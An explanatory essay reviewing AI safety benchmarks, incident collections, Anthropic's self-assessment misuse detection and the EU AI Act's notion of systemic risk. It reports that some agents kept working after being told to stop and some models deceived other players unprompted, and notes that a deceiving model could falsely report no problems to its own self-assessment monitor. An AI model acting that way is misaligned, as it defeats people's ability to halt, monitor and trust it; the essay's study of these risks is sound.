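*ForesightSafety Bench* covers much of what the six benchmarks left out. It has 94 risk dimensions in 20 groups, including agents' autonomy, misuse of science, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks such as self-replication and loss of control. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models and found that nearly all did well on ordinary content safety and safety in industries such as health care and finance. The models did much worse on autonomy, science, robotics, social behaviour and existential risk. Some agents kept working after a person told them to stop, and some models deceived other players in strategic games without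 being asked.

Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had years to train models against familiar content risks, while definitions of the newer risks are still changing. They also think that many safeguards teach models to avoid sensitive words rather than to consider the consequences of their actions. Both explanations are plausible, but each group of risks has its own tests, and the tests of autonomy may be harder. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and an early version of Gemini 3.

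The Systemic Risk Index from EuroSafeAI, which Emmerson and colleagues describe, follows the EU Code more closely. The September 2026 version sorts 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks under the four systemic risks and gives results for 18 models. The pipeline tests each item in three stages:

1. A model answers the original item. This result doesn't count towards the final score, because the model may have seen the item in training.
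2. The researchers reword or reframe the item, or ask the model to reconsider its answer.
3. Another language model places the request in an invented workplace, with a job description, documents and earlier messages.

The workplace setting can change the result. Qwen 3.7 Flash fell from 81 on the original items to 64 in the workplace scenarios, while GLM 5 rose from 80 to 86. Every model also scored 14 to 37 points lower when the index counted only its worst response to each item instead of the average. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average.

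Rewriting an item can also change what it tests. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of rewritten items kept the original harm, but only two thirds of the manipulation items did. The scenarios resemble office work, but the researchers apparently score written responses, so the index can measure what a model says it would do more easily than what it would do with real access.

The dashboard has one feature that content benchmarks lack. Users can choose how much a model's general capability counts against it:

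*score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a measure of capability, and *w* is the weight that the user gives to capability. In an invented example, a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, while a weak one has 60 and 20. The strong model leads by 80 to 60 when *w* is 0, but the weak model leads by 69 to 57 when *w* is 0.5. Capability hardly matters for an insult, but giving it weight makes some sense for loss of control, because a badly behaved model that can't do much is less dangerous than a slightly unreliable one that can run a company's servers.

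### Harms that people find by looking

Another approach is to start from past failures. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 700 reported incidents and collects 68 conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved. It also provides a corrected version of each conversation and tests ten moderation systems on both sets.

OpenAI's moderation tool caught eight of the 68 failures, Google's Perspective seven and Microsoft's Azure tool 33. Azure wrongly flagged one corrected conversation, and the other two flagged none. Many of the missed failures were outside the tools' scope. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, such as a Meta chatbot calling a Dutch politician a terrorist, and a filter can't recognise a false statement without access to the facts. In other incidents, chatbots promised customers free products or criticised their own company, which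 no common harm taxonomy covers.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o their own ten categories, it caught 61 of the 68 failures and wrongly flagged five corrected conversations. The categories probably helped, but GPT-4o is also much larger than most filters and read each conversation as a whole. The systems date from early 2025. Le Jeune and colleagues also warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

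RealHarm shows that content lists miss ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones, but it can't show which catastrophes to prepare for. Nearly 90% of its incidents mainly damaged a company's reputation, a share that partly reflects its reliance on public reports. A list based on past incidents also leaves out anything that hasn't happened yet, so RealHarm recommends using theoretical lists alongside it.

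A developer can also search its own traffic for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After Claude responds to a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

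Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is the most direct evidence that a developer's existing classifiers can miss important problems in real use. Self-assessment probably succeeded partly because the model judges the whole conversation and can describe an unfamiliar problem in its own words. The method also improves as the models do, while an older classifier keeps the categories its developers gave it.

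On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed. Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so reviewers would depend heavily on the urgency score.

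The method seems much better suited to misuse by people than to loss of control. A model that was deceiving its developers would have a reason to report no problems in its own conversations, so the developers would need a separate monitor to detect the deception.

### Whether this is a fair criticism of content lists

Developers of content classifiers can reasonably object that they never meant these tools to detect loss of control. Llama Guard and AILuminate are both for conversations with chatbots. A "loss of control" category might even do harm if operators relied on a guard model that can't see an agent's actions and stopped monitoring those actions themselves.

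Critics reply that people read the scores as measures of overall safety anyway. Prandi and colleagues warn that a company could report extensive testing for bias and hallucination while leaving whole categories of risk unexamined. In the EuroSafeAI survey, 20 of the 21 people who explored the dashboard said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. The sample was small, and people reported their own understanding. But the researchers had designed the dashboard to make its limits visible, so readers of an ordinary leaderboard would probably do worse.

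The objection is a defense of the lists themselves, not of a developer who presents a content score as proof that an agent is safe. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing the list of harms next to the score and naming the systemic risks they didn't test.

### Whether catastrophic lists push rights aside

By contrast, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act defines systemic risk too narrowly because it focuses on the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model trained with less computation could still do widespread damage if banks, employers and public agencies all relied on it.

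Hacker and colleagues discuss three examples: large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental effects. A widely used model that gives biased answers can spread the same bias through hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Each rejected applicant sees only one decision, but together the decisions can shut a group out of jobs and credit. Financial regulators have long treated connections of this kind as the core of systemic risk, since one bank's failure can bring down others. Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, does better than the AI Act because it names fundamental rights as one of four areas of systemic risk, along with illegal content, elections and civic debate, and the wellbeing of minors and the public.

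The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but none of the Code's four named risks is about them. *Bench-2-CoP* therefore had to count discriminatory bias under harmful manipulation, even though rejecting a qualified applicant because of her ethnicity doesn't manipulate anyone.

Discrimination is not on this list, but the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. *Bench-2-CoP* found 56,249 questions on discriminatory bias in public benchmarks and 17 on CBRN weapons. But about 96% of the bias questions come from BBQ, which asks models about short, ambiguous stories and covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western perspective. A model could pass that test and still rank job applicants unfairly. Detecting this would require comparing many hiring decisions, because each answer could be inoffensive on its own.
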